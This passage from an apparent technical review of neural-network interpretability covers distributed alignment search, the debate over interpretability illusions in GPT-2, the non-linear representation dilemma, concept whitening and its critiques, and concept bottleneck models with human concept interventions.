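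To see what these coordinates contained, Geiger and colleagues trained a second rotation inside them. In the first network, they tried to isolate the identity of *w* within the coordinates for *w* = *x*. The best IIA was 51%, about chance, so the coordinates seemed to encode whether the objects were equal but not what they were. In BERT, the second rotation split the coordinates for "the first word implies the second" into one part for each word, with an IIA of 97–98%, so those coordinates held the two words rather than the relation between them.

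The original score could not reveal that the coordinates in BERT carried both whole words, rather than only the yes-or-no relation between them. Swapping both words also swaps their relation, so the output changes exactly as the algorithm predicts. BERT therefore used these coordinates, but they did not isolate the relation.

### Boundless DAS and the Alpaca model

DAS requires someone to choose how many coordinates a variable gets. In a layer with 1,024 coordinates, a complete search would mean training a rotation for every size from 1 to 1,024. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the size instead.

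The rotated coordinates stand in a row, and each variable gets the stretch between two movable boundaries, *b*₁ and *b*₂. During training, the swap is partial. Coordinate *k* takes a fraction *m* of its value from the source and the rest from the base, where

*m* = σ((*k* − *b*₁)/β) × σ((*b*₂ − *k*)/β)

and σ is the sigmoid, a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The fraction is near 1 well inside the stretch and near 0 well outside it. Because it changes smoothly at the edges, gradient descent can move the boundaries along with the rotation. The value of β shrinks as training goes on, which sharpens the edges, and for the final evaluation every fraction becomes exactly 0 or 1.

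Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to follow instructions. They gave it a price range and an amount, and told it to say yes only if the amount fell within the range. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. They tested four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly:

| What the algorithm stores | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
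|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| That, and whether it is below the upper bound | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The range itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The first two scored about as well as one could expect. Alpaca makes errors that the algorithm doesn't, which usually lowers IIA, although a swap sometimes corrects an error and raises IIA above 0.85. Where the method succeeded, a variable took up 5–10% of the 4,096 coordinates in an Alpaca layer, so even a yes-or-no variable occupied a few hundred coordinates rather than a single axis.

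The rotation has 16.8 million entries, so it might have merely fitted the training examples. To check, Wu and colleagues trained a rotation on the range from $5.49 to $8.49 and tested it on the range from $2.51 to $5.51. IIA was 0.94 on the training range and 0.95 on the test range. Rotations for the two-variable algorithm also kept an IIA of 0.83 when irrelevant text came before the instructions, or when the model had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no".

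The same tests exposed a false positive. In a model with Alpaca's architecture but random weights, Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 0.69, barely above the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer. The IIA dropped to zero on every transfer test. Transfer is therefore better evidence than the original score, particularly in large models, which contain more random structure that a search can exploit.

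These results cover only the algorithms that researchers thought to test. A low score also doesn't prove that a variable is absent, since the network may store it in another layer or in a non-linear form. *PLOT* (2026) points out that trying many layers takes a lot of computation, and proposes a faster way to find the right place. Researchers still use DAS, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies it to study how language models pick the right pronoun.

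### Effects through an inactive pathway

A swap can produce the predicted output without changing the part of the network that normally computes the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen in a network that copies a number from input to output through three hidden units. Unit 1 holds the number but doesn't affect the output. Unit 2 is always 0, though changing it would strongly affect the output. Unit 3 carries the number from the input to the output.

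Suppose that the base input is 1, the source input is 5, and we swap along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2, which is (1, 1, 0)/√2:

| | Weight in the output | Base | Source | Base after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Unit 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Unit 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Output | | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The output changes from 1 to 5, as if the swap had replaced the stored number, but unit 3 still holds 1. The swap along this direction takes the difference between the inputs, as represented in unit 1, and writes part of it into unit 2, which is never active in normal operation. The DAS training objective favors any direction that changes the output correctly, so training can converge on one like this.

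Transformers have room for many such directions. Each block contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which expands the activation vector into a larger set of neurons and then compresses it. In GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, each MLP has 3,072 neurons and 768 outputs. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation space therefore have no effect on the MLP's output, and any of them could serve as unit 1.

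Makelov and colleagues tested this on sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives something to someone. GPT-2 should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model does this by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction for name position among that MLP's neurons, and another in the residual stream after the same layer. They measured how far a swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it:

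| What the swap replaced | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation vector | −8% | 123.6% |

(For the residual stream, "disconnected" means that the three attention heads known to read name position ignore that part.)

The MLP direction lost most of its effect when the part that cannot influence the output was removed. Swapping the whole MLP did not reduce the model's preference at all, which is hard to explain if the MLP normally passes on the name's position. Makelov and colleagues consider it unlikely that another part of the layer always cancels the signal. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. In the residual stream, by contrast, all three tests gave much the same result, so DAS can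 find a direction that the model uses.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who invented DAS, disputed the diagnosis in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that swapping along the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would count as a failure to find anything. A measure based on preference can exaggerate such an effect, because a model that barely favours one name can lose half its preference and still give the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that several components may contribute to the answer, in which case one that consistently removes half the preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

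In a second experiment by Makelov and colleagues, swaps did change a larger GPT-2's answers, for example making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But they had trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction is trained only to return the source's answer and would probably fail on any other fact. This criticism is fair, and the transfer tests on Alpaca are an example of a better experiment.

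Their third argument is less convincing. In the copying network, they apply the test of removing the disconnected part to unit 3, which plainly carries the number. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the correct direction seems to fail the test. However, they use the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a swap along a direction of length one, and rescaling the remaining part to that length restores the full effect. The same is true of the misleading direction, because this network's output depends on a single direction in the hidden layer. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in the copying network, though it may in GPT-2.

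Wu and colleagues also object to the word "illusion", because activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore. But both groups found that DAS works for name position in the residual stream and changes almost none of the model's answers when applied to the MLP. Geiger, a co-author of the reply, later co-authored the published version of the paper it criticised.

### How flexible the map may be

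Interchange interventions can use any reversible map from neurons to new coordinates, not just a rotation. A more flexible map might find variables that a rotation misses, but the match it finds might also come from the map rather than the network. Geiger and colleagues saw a hint of this when they ran DAS on untrained networks. IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

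Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, tried linear maps that can stretch and skew the axes as well as rotate them. Their recurrent networks read a series of symbols and then had to produce the same number of symbols. A program can do this with a single count that goes up during reading and down during writing, or with two counts, stopping when they are equal.

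In networks that used the same symbol for reading and writing, rotations gave a fairly low IIA for both programs, while the freer linear map exceeded 95% for both. This is possible because the single count is the difference between the other two. A skewed map can define one variable partly in terms of another, whereas a rotation has to keep the variables at right angles. Grant and colleagues conclude that the freer map lets people control the network through such variables, but reveals less about which program the network uses.

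Sutter and colleagues removed the restriction to linear maps altogether. Their theorem, that a suitable map can match any network to any algorithm for its task, rests on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, so no layer loses information.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has at least one activation vector that leads to it.
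4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption lets the map distinguish every input and so compute the values the algorithm's variables would take. The third assumption ensures that, after any swap, the map can return an activation that leads to the algorithm's answer. Such a map is in effect a very large lookup table. The theorem proves that it exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples.

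Sutter and colleagues returned to the task of comparing two pairs of objects, but learned non-linear maps in the form of small reversible neural networks. With rotations, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) fell sharply by the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With the non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so they could no longer use it to tell where the network stored the two comparisons. The most complex map still achieved an IIA above 80% in an untrained network.

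They then used the task with the two names on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one variable recorded the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size, although these models could not do the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the model can do the task. In the largest model, a map with eight layers was almost perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

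Restricting the map to be linear limits how much of the algorithm it can carry out. A rotation cannot compute whether *w* equals *x* from separate records of *w* and *x*, because equality is not a linear function of the two. If a rotated coordinate behaves like "*w* = *x*", the network must have computed at least part of the comparison. A non-linear map can compare the objects itself, swap the result and convert everything back into activations. Hewitt and Liang preferred simple probes because of the same concern, but the map's contribution is easier to overlook in an interchange intervention because the output comes from the network.

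The Pythia results support this reasoning. During training, the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, and came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive, but say they have no formal argument for preferring linear maps. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may learn part of the task too. And if the network stores a variable non-linearly, as the small recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues did, a rotation will miss it. A non-linear map could find such a variable, but no one has a principled limit for how complex that map may be. Sutter and colleagues call this trade-off the *non-linear representation dilemma*.

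Testing on new examples partly solves this problem. Sutter and colleagues' non-linear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names, but IIA was low when the names had not appeared in training. An ordinary held-out test would therefore have missed the failure. The test examples have to differ from the training examples in some way that should not affect the proposed variable, as the new price ranges did for Alpaca.

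Work from late 2026 suggests that linearity is not a sufficient safeguard either. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows, in theory and in experiments, that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into something that imitates the proposed variable. More flexible maps increase the risk, and one type made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions does not establish where the network represents each variable.

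*Parasite Features* still suggests trying more expressive maps when simple ones fail, using tasks difficult enough to expose an imitation. Finding an imitation in one set of coordinates doesn't rule out a real variable elsewhere, perhaps in non-linear form.

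## Concept whitening as a way to train a layer's axes

The rotations in the previous section did not change the network, so they could only find an arrangement that ordinary training had already produced. Chen and colleagues change the layer itself. Their module, *concept whitening*, removes the correlations between a layer's axes and then rotates the axes so that each chosen concept has its own. The rest of the network keeps training with the module in place, and later layers take its output as input.

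A direction in an ordinary layer may represent a concept badly for two reasons. First, if all the activations lie far from the origin, the arrows from the origin to any two concepts point almost the same way. Subtracting the mean solves this. Second, the activations may form a long, thin cloud. Even after the mean is subtracted, two unrelated concepts near the same end of the cloud have a high cosine similarity, so an arrow towards one also picks up the other.

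### The module

Many image networks already contain a step that concept whitening can replace. Batch normalisation shifts and scales each axis to a standard mean and variance, which helps training, but it leaves the correlations between axes. Concept whitening removes these too, in three steps:

1. Subtract the mean activation vector *μ* from each activation vector *z*.
2. Multiply by a whitening matrix *W*, chosen so that *W*ᵀ*W* = Σ⁻¹. Here Σ is the covariance matrix of all the activations.
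3. Multiply by *Q*ᵀ, where *Q* is an orthogonal matrix whose column *q*ⱼ is the axis for concept *j*.

The output is *Q*ᵀ*W*(*z* − *μ*). After the second step, the covariance is *W*Σ*W*ᵀ, which equals the identity matrix because Σ = (*W*ᵀ*W*)⁻¹ = *W*⁻¹(*W*ᵀ)⁻¹. Every axis therefore has variance 1, and no two axes are correlated.

The third step doesn't undo this. If *W* meets the condition, so does *Q*ᵀ*W*:

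(*Q*ᵀ*W*)ᵀ(*Q*ᵀ*W*) = *W*ᵀ*QQ*ᵀ*W* = *W*ᵀ*W* = Σ⁻¹

Whitening therefore fixes the shape of the cloud but leaves its orientation open, and concept whitening uses that freedom to line up the concepts. Given *n*ⱼ example images for each concept *j*, it looks for the *Q* that maximises

Σⱼ (1/*n*ⱼ) Σᵢ *q*ⱼᵀ*W*(*z*ᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ − *μ*), subject to *Q*ᵀ*Q* = *I*

The objective maximises the average score of each concept's examples on that concept's axis. It does not penalise high scores on other concepts' axes, so only the requirement that the axes be at right angles separates the concepts.

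With a single concept, the best axis points toward the mean of the concept's whitened examples. If *m* is their mean before whitening, the score of any input is proportional to (*m* − *μ*)ᵀΣ⁻¹(*z* − *μ*). This is close to the classifier formula that Sadeghi and Becker use, so one whitened axis is much like a probe. Concept whitening also keeps the axes for different concepts at right angles and trains the network with those axes in place.

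### A worked example

Suppose that a layer has two neurons and that four kinds of image are equally common:

| Image | Original | Whitened | Rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (3, −1) | (1, −1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Dog | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Neither | (−3, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−1.41, 0) |
| Neither | (−3, −1) | (−1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |

The original vectors for cats and dogs have a cosine similarity of (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 because both point mainly along neuron 1. The mean is already zero, neuron 1 has variance 9, and neuron 2 has variance 1, so whitening only divides neuron 1's activations by 3. This reduces their cosine similarity to 0. Both vectors still have two nonzero coordinates, so a 45-degree rotation is needed to put cats on the first axis and dogs on the second.

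In this case, batch normalisation would have done the same as whitening, since the two neurons are uncorrelated to begin with. Tilting the original cloud by 45 degrees correlates them and gives both a variance of 5. Batch normalisation then scales them equally, so the cosine stays at 0.8, but whitening still reduces it to 0.

### Alternating between two tasks

Training alternates between the network's main task and the concept examples. The network trains on the main task for 20 batches while *Q* stays fixed and running averages keep *W* and *μ* up to date. Then a batch of concept images updates only *Q*.

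An ordinary gradient step would spoil the right angles. Densifier repairs them after each step, but Chen and colleagues use an update that preserves them, the Cayley transform. If *G* is the gradient of the loss (the objective with its sign reversed) and η the step size, then

*A* = *GQ*ᵀ − *QG*ᵀ

*Q* ← (*I* + η*A*/2)⁻¹(*I* − η*A*/2)*Q*

Transposing *A* flips its sign. Transposing the factor in front of *Q* therefore gives that factor's inverse, which means the factor is orthogonal. The product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so *Q* remains a rotation after every update. In two dimensions, each update turns the axes by some angle.

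Chen and colleagues take small steps, which makes sense because the activations change throughout training. Their own reason is that they consider the problem intractable to solve directly, but for fixed activation vectors, applying Densifier's *UV*ᵀ step to the matrix of concept means gives an exact solution.

In a convolutional layer, each axis holds a map of values, one for each position in the image. The module whitens and rotates the vector at every position. To update *Q*, it condenses each map into one number by taking the maximum in each small region and averaging these maxima. Later layers still receive the full map.

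The concept images train only the rotation, so the earlier layers don't learn to recognise anything from them. If a layer doesn't yet distinguish an airplane from a patch of sky, the "airplane" axis will represent the closest feature the layer has.

### Results on photographs of places

Chen and colleagues took four networks already trained on Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene, and replaced one batch normalisation layer in each with a concept whitening layer. Their concepts were everyday objects cropped from photographs in another dataset, MS COCO. After one more pass through the training data, accuracy was within one percentage point of the original. For example, it fell from 54.5% to 53.9% in ResNet18 and rose from 55.3% to 55.5% in DenseNet161. Increasing the number of concepts from three to nine lowered accuracy by less than half a point.

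They then measured how well the layer separated seven concepts. For each pair of concepts, they divided the average cosine similarity between images of different concepts by the geometric mean of the average similarities within each concept. In the sixteenth layer of ResNet18, this ratio averaged 0.94 in the standard network and 0.35 with concept whitening. It was still 0.85 in a third network, which had an extra loss that trained some of its axes to classify the concepts, so training a layer to tell concepts apart evidently does not put them at right angles. The low ratio with concept whitening comes mostly from the whitening step, though. Rotation preserves angles, so the ratio is little evidence of whether each concept lies on its own axis.

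The evidence for that comes from *concept purity*, the AUROC of an axis with images of its concept as positives and images of the 79 other MS COCO objects as negatives. In the sixteenth layer, concept purity was 0.99 for "airplane", 0.97 for "person" and 0.91 for "bed". Across 14 concepts and eight layers, whitened axes generally scored higher than TCAV's concept vectors and the best single filter of an ordinary network.

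The comparison with TCAV may make whitening look better than it is. Chen and colleagues trained the TCAV vectors to distinguish cropped objects from random Places365 scenes, but tested whether they could distinguish one cropped object from others. A vector that partly encoded the look of a close-up would do badly on that test.

To test whether the network uses an axis, they shuffled its values among the test images and divided the resulting loss by the original loss. Shuffling the "airplane" axis greatly increased the loss for "airfield" and left the loss for "bedroom" almost unchanged. This is good evidence that the later layers use the axis, but the test measures the effect of all the information on the axis, including any that is unrelated to the concept.

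### The "airplane" axis in early layers

With the module in the second layer, the images that scored highest on the "airplane" axis mostly showed white or grey objects on a blue background. The top images for "bed" tended to have warm colours, and those for "person" tended to have dark backgrounds with vertical streaks of light. By the sixteenth layer, the top images showed the objects themselves.

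Chen and colleagues tracked individual photographs through networks that had the module at different depths. A blue bed ranked higher on "airplane" than on "bed" in the early layers, and the order reversed in the deeper ones. A sunset ranked low on the "airplane" axis in the early layers because of its warm colours, but higher in the deeper layers. They suggest this may be because the network uses skies to detect airplanes.

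They present these patterns as a way to discover what a network relies on before it can represent a complex concept. But the patterns depend partly on how the method reduces each activation map to a single number. When they used the plain average instead, the second layer's "person" axis picked out dense textures. When they used the maximum, its "bed" axis responded to boundaries between colours. An axis in an early layer is therefore best treated as one of several crude stand-ins for its concept.

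### Reading one concept from another's axis

Despite its name, concept purity measures how well an axis detects its concept, not whether it encodes only that concept. An axis that gives every airplane a score of 10, every bird 5 and everything else 0 has a perfect AUROC for airplanes, but its scores also identify every bird. Testing for exclusivity requires trying to predict other concepts from the same scores.

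Whitening doesn't guarantee success on that test, because uncorrelated axes can still depend on each other. In the final column of the worked example, the two axes have zero correlation because one or the other is 0 for every image, but the cat axis carries information about dogs. A quarter of all images contain a dog, but none do when the cat axis is at 1.41 or −1.41, and half do when it is at 0.

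Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested this with a network that had to decide whether handwritten digits from 1 to 6 were less than 4. They aligned one axis with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", and left "is a 3" and the remaining axes unassigned. In most runs only one of the two axes detected its concept well, so they examined a run in which both had an AUROC above 0.9. That run also passed Chen and colleagues' other checks, with less correlation between axes and lower similarity between concepts.

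They then gave a small convolutional network the output of a single axis and trained it to recognise each of the three digits. Its accuracy was over 95% for every digit and every axis, including the unassigned axes. Always answering "no" would be right about five times in six, so this is less impressive than it looks, though still far above that baseline. The main reason is probably that each axis outputs a map of values. Purity uses only one number per map, while the small network, like the later layers of the original, could use all of them.

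This can mislead anyone who tries to explain the network's decisions. Being a 1 and being a 2 matter equally for whether a digit is less than 4. But the final layer gave the axis for 1s a weight of 0.874 and the axis for 2s only 0.056, so a reader who trusted the axis labels would conclude that being a 2 hardly affects the network's output.

*Towards Robust Metrics For Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar conclusion in a broader comparison. It measured impurity by training small networks to predict every concept from each concept's representation, then comparing the results with how well the true labels predict one another, so that correlations between labels would not count against the representation. On synthetic images, whitened axes were at least as impure as those of methods trained without concept labels, even when each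 map was condensed into one number. Full maps were more impure than condensed ones. The score also gets worse when an axis fails to detect its own concept, so weak detection may explain part of this result.

Other work has tested the whitening step without the rotation. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, studied networks whose answer depends on a set of labelled concept units and a set of unnamed ones. One of their datasets was CUB, which contains photographs of 200 bird species with labelled attributes such as beak shape. They replaced the concept values of each photograph with those of another, randomly chosen photograph. If the network relied on its concept units, this should ruin its accuracy:

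| How the network separated named from unnamed units | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with random concepts |
|---|---|---|
| No separation | 79% | 75% |
| Whitening | 79% | 60% |
| Penalty on mutual information | 76% | 19% |

Mutual information is zero only when two variables are independent, so the penalty targets the dependence that whitening can miss. The whitened network still got most of the information it needed from the unnamed units. Whitening did better on knee X-rays, where accuracy with random concepts fell to 38%, about the same as with the penalty.

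### Concepts that occur together

Whitening also requires the axes to be uncorrelated, but many sets of concepts are correlated. Airplanes and skies, for example, appear in the same photographs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement may be too strong for some tasks.

The problem depends on whether the second concept has its own axis. If "sky" has none, the "airplane" axis can absorb it, a criticism Zhou and Gerych (2026) make in *ConceptBasis*. This can happen because each axis follows the average of its concept's examples, and an average photograph of an airplane includes sky.

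If "sky" does have an axis, the distortion is reversed. Suppose the two concepts have a correlation of 0.8. If two uncorrelated axes share the error evenly, each can reach a correlation of at most 0.89 with its own concept. To reach that maximum, the "airplane" axis must add 1.49 times the presence of an airplane and subtract 0.75 times the presence of sky (both standardised), so an airplane in a hangar would score higher than one in flight.

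Zhou and Gerych instead train a small network on top of a frozen image model so that the effects of different concepts become nearly perpendicular. They estimate each concept's effect while holding the other labelled concepts constant. To test the method, they added up an image's scores on ten attributes and used the total to pick the image out of 278. The right image was among the top five 57% of the time with no correction, 66% when they replaced the directions with the nearest perpendicular set without training, and 73% with the trained network. About half of the improvement therefore required changing the activations as well as making the directions perpendicular.

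Their method detected concepts less well than simple group averages, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.91, because an average can use the sky as a clue that an image contains an airplane. An axis can therefore score higher on "purity", as measured by AUROC, by also encoding things that tend to appear with its concept.

Concepts in a hierarchy are a common case of correlation, since every Fuji apple is also an apple. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification*, tried plain whitening on photographs of 21 agricultural classes. On the plane formed by the axes for Melrose and Fuji apples, nearly all test images gathered in one corner. (Chen and colleagues had found that their axes could distinguish buses from cars, so similar concepts don't always defeat the method.)

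Dai and colleagues add a term to the objective that rewards the network when images of a parent concept also score on its children's axes. During training, they also keep sibling classes a minimum distance apart, but closer to each other than to their cousins. In their plots, the apple varieties then form separate clusters within a larger apple region. Accuracy was 69.5%, against 69.3% with plain whitening, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs, so the plots are the main evidence for better axes.

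*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports a finding similar to that of *ConceptBasis*, but for two language models rather than for images. It computed concept vectors from whitened activations. The vectors for a mathematical concept and its parent were nearly perpendicular, much like those for two unrelated concepts, so the hierarchy could not be recovered from the angles alone.

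### Subspaces and free axes

Most axes in a whitened layer have no name. In a study of skin lesions, Chen and colleagues named two of 512 axes, one for patients under 20 and one for lesions of at least 10 mm. Shuffling the age axis made no difference to the diagnosis. The size axis mattered more than most, but the most important axis was unnamed. Based on the images that scored highest on it, this axis appeared to respond to the borders of lesions, which doctors also consider important. A doctor would need to label the borders to confirm this.

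Barton, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Granularity Concept Whitening for Neural Network Interpretability*, address both the unnamed axes and the related concepts. They divide axes into groups, or subspaces, one for each broad concept. The "beak" subspace, for example, might contain an axis for "long beak", an axis for "short beak" and a *free* axis with no label of its own. Their objective has two parts:

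- An image with a specific label, such as "long beak", should score high on that label's axis, as in plain concept whitening.
- An image with only the broad label "beak" should score high on whichever axis in the beak subspace already responds to it most.

The second part lets a free axis specialise in something nobody labelled, but only within its subspace. Barton and colleagues tested this with the colour of a bird's nape. They gave labels for black, green, red and white napes, and included blue napes only under the broad concept. The free axis then responded most to blue-naped birds. This evidence is suggestive but thin, because it consists of only the eight highest-scoring photographs. The same display revealed a fault in the labelled "green nape" axis, as several of its top images showed green leaves behind the bird.

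Barton and colleagues systematically compared the methods on CUB, using 36 specific concepts in nine groups and placing the module in the seventh of eight possible positions in ResNet-18. The new method's concept axes had an average AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.67 for plain concept whitening and 0.77 for a concept bottleneck model, which predicts the labelled concepts before its answer. With everyday objects and Places365, the new method again beat the bottleneck model, 0.87 to 0.78, but its lead over plain whitening largely disappeared in the deeper layers. They explain that animals, food and sports equipment are easy to separate anyway, unlike a bird's nape, back and throat.

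The same paper also reports an AUC of 0.616 for the large CUB set, with the same kind of network and the module in the same position. This "baseline AUC" covers the whole space, with all other concepts as negatives. It rises to 0.865 when the test stays within the correct subspace, where a red nape is compared only with other napes. The paper describes the 0.82 in nearly the same terms as the 0.616 and does not explain the gap, so it is safest to compare 0.82 only with 0.77 and 0.67, and 0.616 only with 0.865. If 0.616 is the better estimate for the whole space, an axis such as "red nape" is a rather poor detector unless one already knows that the picture shows a nape.

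The rise to 0.865 also doesn't prove that the subspaces caused the improvement. Ruling out other body parts changes the task, and might help plain whitening too. Barton and colleagues argue that the comparison isn't well defined for a method without subspaces, but one could still test plain whitening's "red nape" axis on nape images alone.

Accuracy usually fell by less than two percentage points and always by less than five. It fell least when the whitened layer was in the middle of the network, but the concepts were clearest near the end.

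The method only partly solves the two problems. With one free axis per group, the large CUB set would account for 45 axes in a layer that has hundreds. Whitening also still forces all axes to be uncorrelated, including those in the same subspace. Chen and colleagues had suggested a looser version, in which axes for related concepts could remain correlated and only the groups had to be uncorrelated with one another. That version would better suit related concepts such as airplanes and skies.

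### Whitening outside image recognition

The mathematics is not specific to images, and researchers have moved the module to other kinds of network. *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (2021) uses it in models that reason about other agents. *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025) places it near the end of a network that classifies crystals from one family. *Keep Calm and Avoid Harmful Content* (2025) applies whitening and concept alignment to a language model's activations, aiming to make its answers safer.

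Full whitening can be hard to combine with less stable forms of training. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) whitens concept units together with units that have no named concept, in agents that learn by trial and error. It computes the whitening matrix in repeated steps, removing more of the correlation each time, but often has to stop early, for example after two steps, because further steps add noise that disrupts learning. Stopping early leaves the units partly correlated, so even the linear separation that whitening is meant to provide is incomplete.

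## Concept bottleneck models and how they are corrected by hand

Concept whitening assigns concepts to some of a layer's axes, but later layers still use all of them, including the hundreds without an assigned concept. In a *concept bottleneck model*, one part of the network, the encoder, turns the input into one number for each labelled concept, and a second part, the head, computes the answer from those numbers alone. A person who disagrees with one of the numbers can overwrite it, and the head then computes a new answer.

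The idea behind concept bottleneck models is older than their name, as Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel note in *CHOQOLATE* (2026). In 2009, Kumar and colleagues compared faces by their attributes, and Lampert and colleagues used attributes learned from some animals to recognise others that were absent from the training images. Networks trained to predict answers directly from pixels soon outperformed both systems, which suggested that predicting through concepts reduced accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues returned to the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) to test whether this was still true with modern networks. Researchers have since widely adopted the design. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 papers on it, over 80% of which deal only with images.

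### Architecture and training

Koh and colleagues start from an ordinary network and resize one layer so that it has as many neurons as there are concepts. Call the layers up to that point *g* and the rest *f*, so that the answer for an input *x* is *f*(*g*(*x*)). Each training example needs the right answer *y* and a label *c*ⱼ for every concept, though new inputs need no labels. The combined loss is

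*L* = *L*(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ Σⱼ *L*ⱼ(*g*ⱼ(*x*), *c*ⱼ)

The first term measures the error in the answer, the second measures the error in each concept, and λ sets the balance between them.

A network can also learn to predict concepts alongside its main task, with one output for a bird's species and another for its wing colour. Overwriting the wing colour in such a network doesn't change the species prediction. In a concept bottleneck model, the head predicts the species from the concepts alone, so overwriting the wing colour changes the head's input. This architecture partly ensures that the model uses the concepts, but the head loses any information they leave out. The design assumes that once the concepts are known, the input adds nothing more about the answer.

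There are three ways to train the two parts:

- **Independent:** train the encoder on the concept labels and, separately, train the head on the true labels.
- **Sequential:** train the encoder first, then train the head on the encoder's predictions.
- **Joint:** train both at once on the combined loss.

An independent head is trained only on correct concepts, so it handles a person's corrections well but not the encoder's mistakes. A sequential head can adapt to those mistakes, for example by giving little weight to a concept that the encoder often gets wrong. Joint training also lets the concept units move away from their labels if that improves the answer. It approaches ordinary training as λ, the weight on the concept loss, goes to zero, and the sequential method as λ goes to infinity.

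### Correcting a concept

Suppose that a model has to decide whether a red bird is a cardinal. Cardinals have a crest, while scarlet tanagers have black wings and no crest. The head multiplies each concept's probability by a weight, adds the results, subtracts 3 and answers "cardinal" if the score is above zero (the numbers are invented):

| Concept | Weight | Encoder's value | After the correction |
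|---|---|---|---|
| Red body | 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Crest | 2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Black wings | −2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Score | | −1.0 | 0.6 |

The bird in the photograph is a cardinal with its crest flattened, so the encoder fails to detect the crest and the classification head predicts the wrong species. A birdwatcher sets the "crest" concept to 1, and the prediction changes to "cardinal". Researchers call this correction an *intervention*. In experiments, they usually simulate the person by copying in the concept's true label.

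The value to enter is less obvious when the head takes logits as input, the unbounded numbers that a sigmoid converts into probabilities, because a probability of 1 corresponds to an infinite logit. Koh and colleagues therefore set the unit to the 95th percentile of its values on the training data if the concept is present, and to the 5th percentile if it is absent. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) still uses these percentiles, but takes them from the predicted probabilities and then converts the result to a logit.

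This rule can fail for rare concepts. Suppose the head adds the logits for "red body" and "crest", subtracts the one for "black wings" and then subtracts 4. The encoder's values in the table correspond to logits of 2.2, −1.4 and −2.2, so the score is again −1.0. If the 95th percentile for "crest" is 2.0, the correction raises the score to 2.4. But if only 4% of the training images show a crest, the 95th percentile probably comes from a bird without one. If that percentile were −0.5, the correction would raise the score only to −0.1, which would not change the answer. Koh and colleagues kept attributes found in as few as 10 of 200 species, or 5%, so some of their attributes may have been near this limit.

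### The original experiments

Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. In the first, a model used ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint, to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays on a scale from 0 to 3. In the second, a model used 112 attributes to identify 200 bird species in the CUB photographs.

| Training | Error in knee grade (root mean square) | Birds misidentified |
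|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Same network, no concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% |

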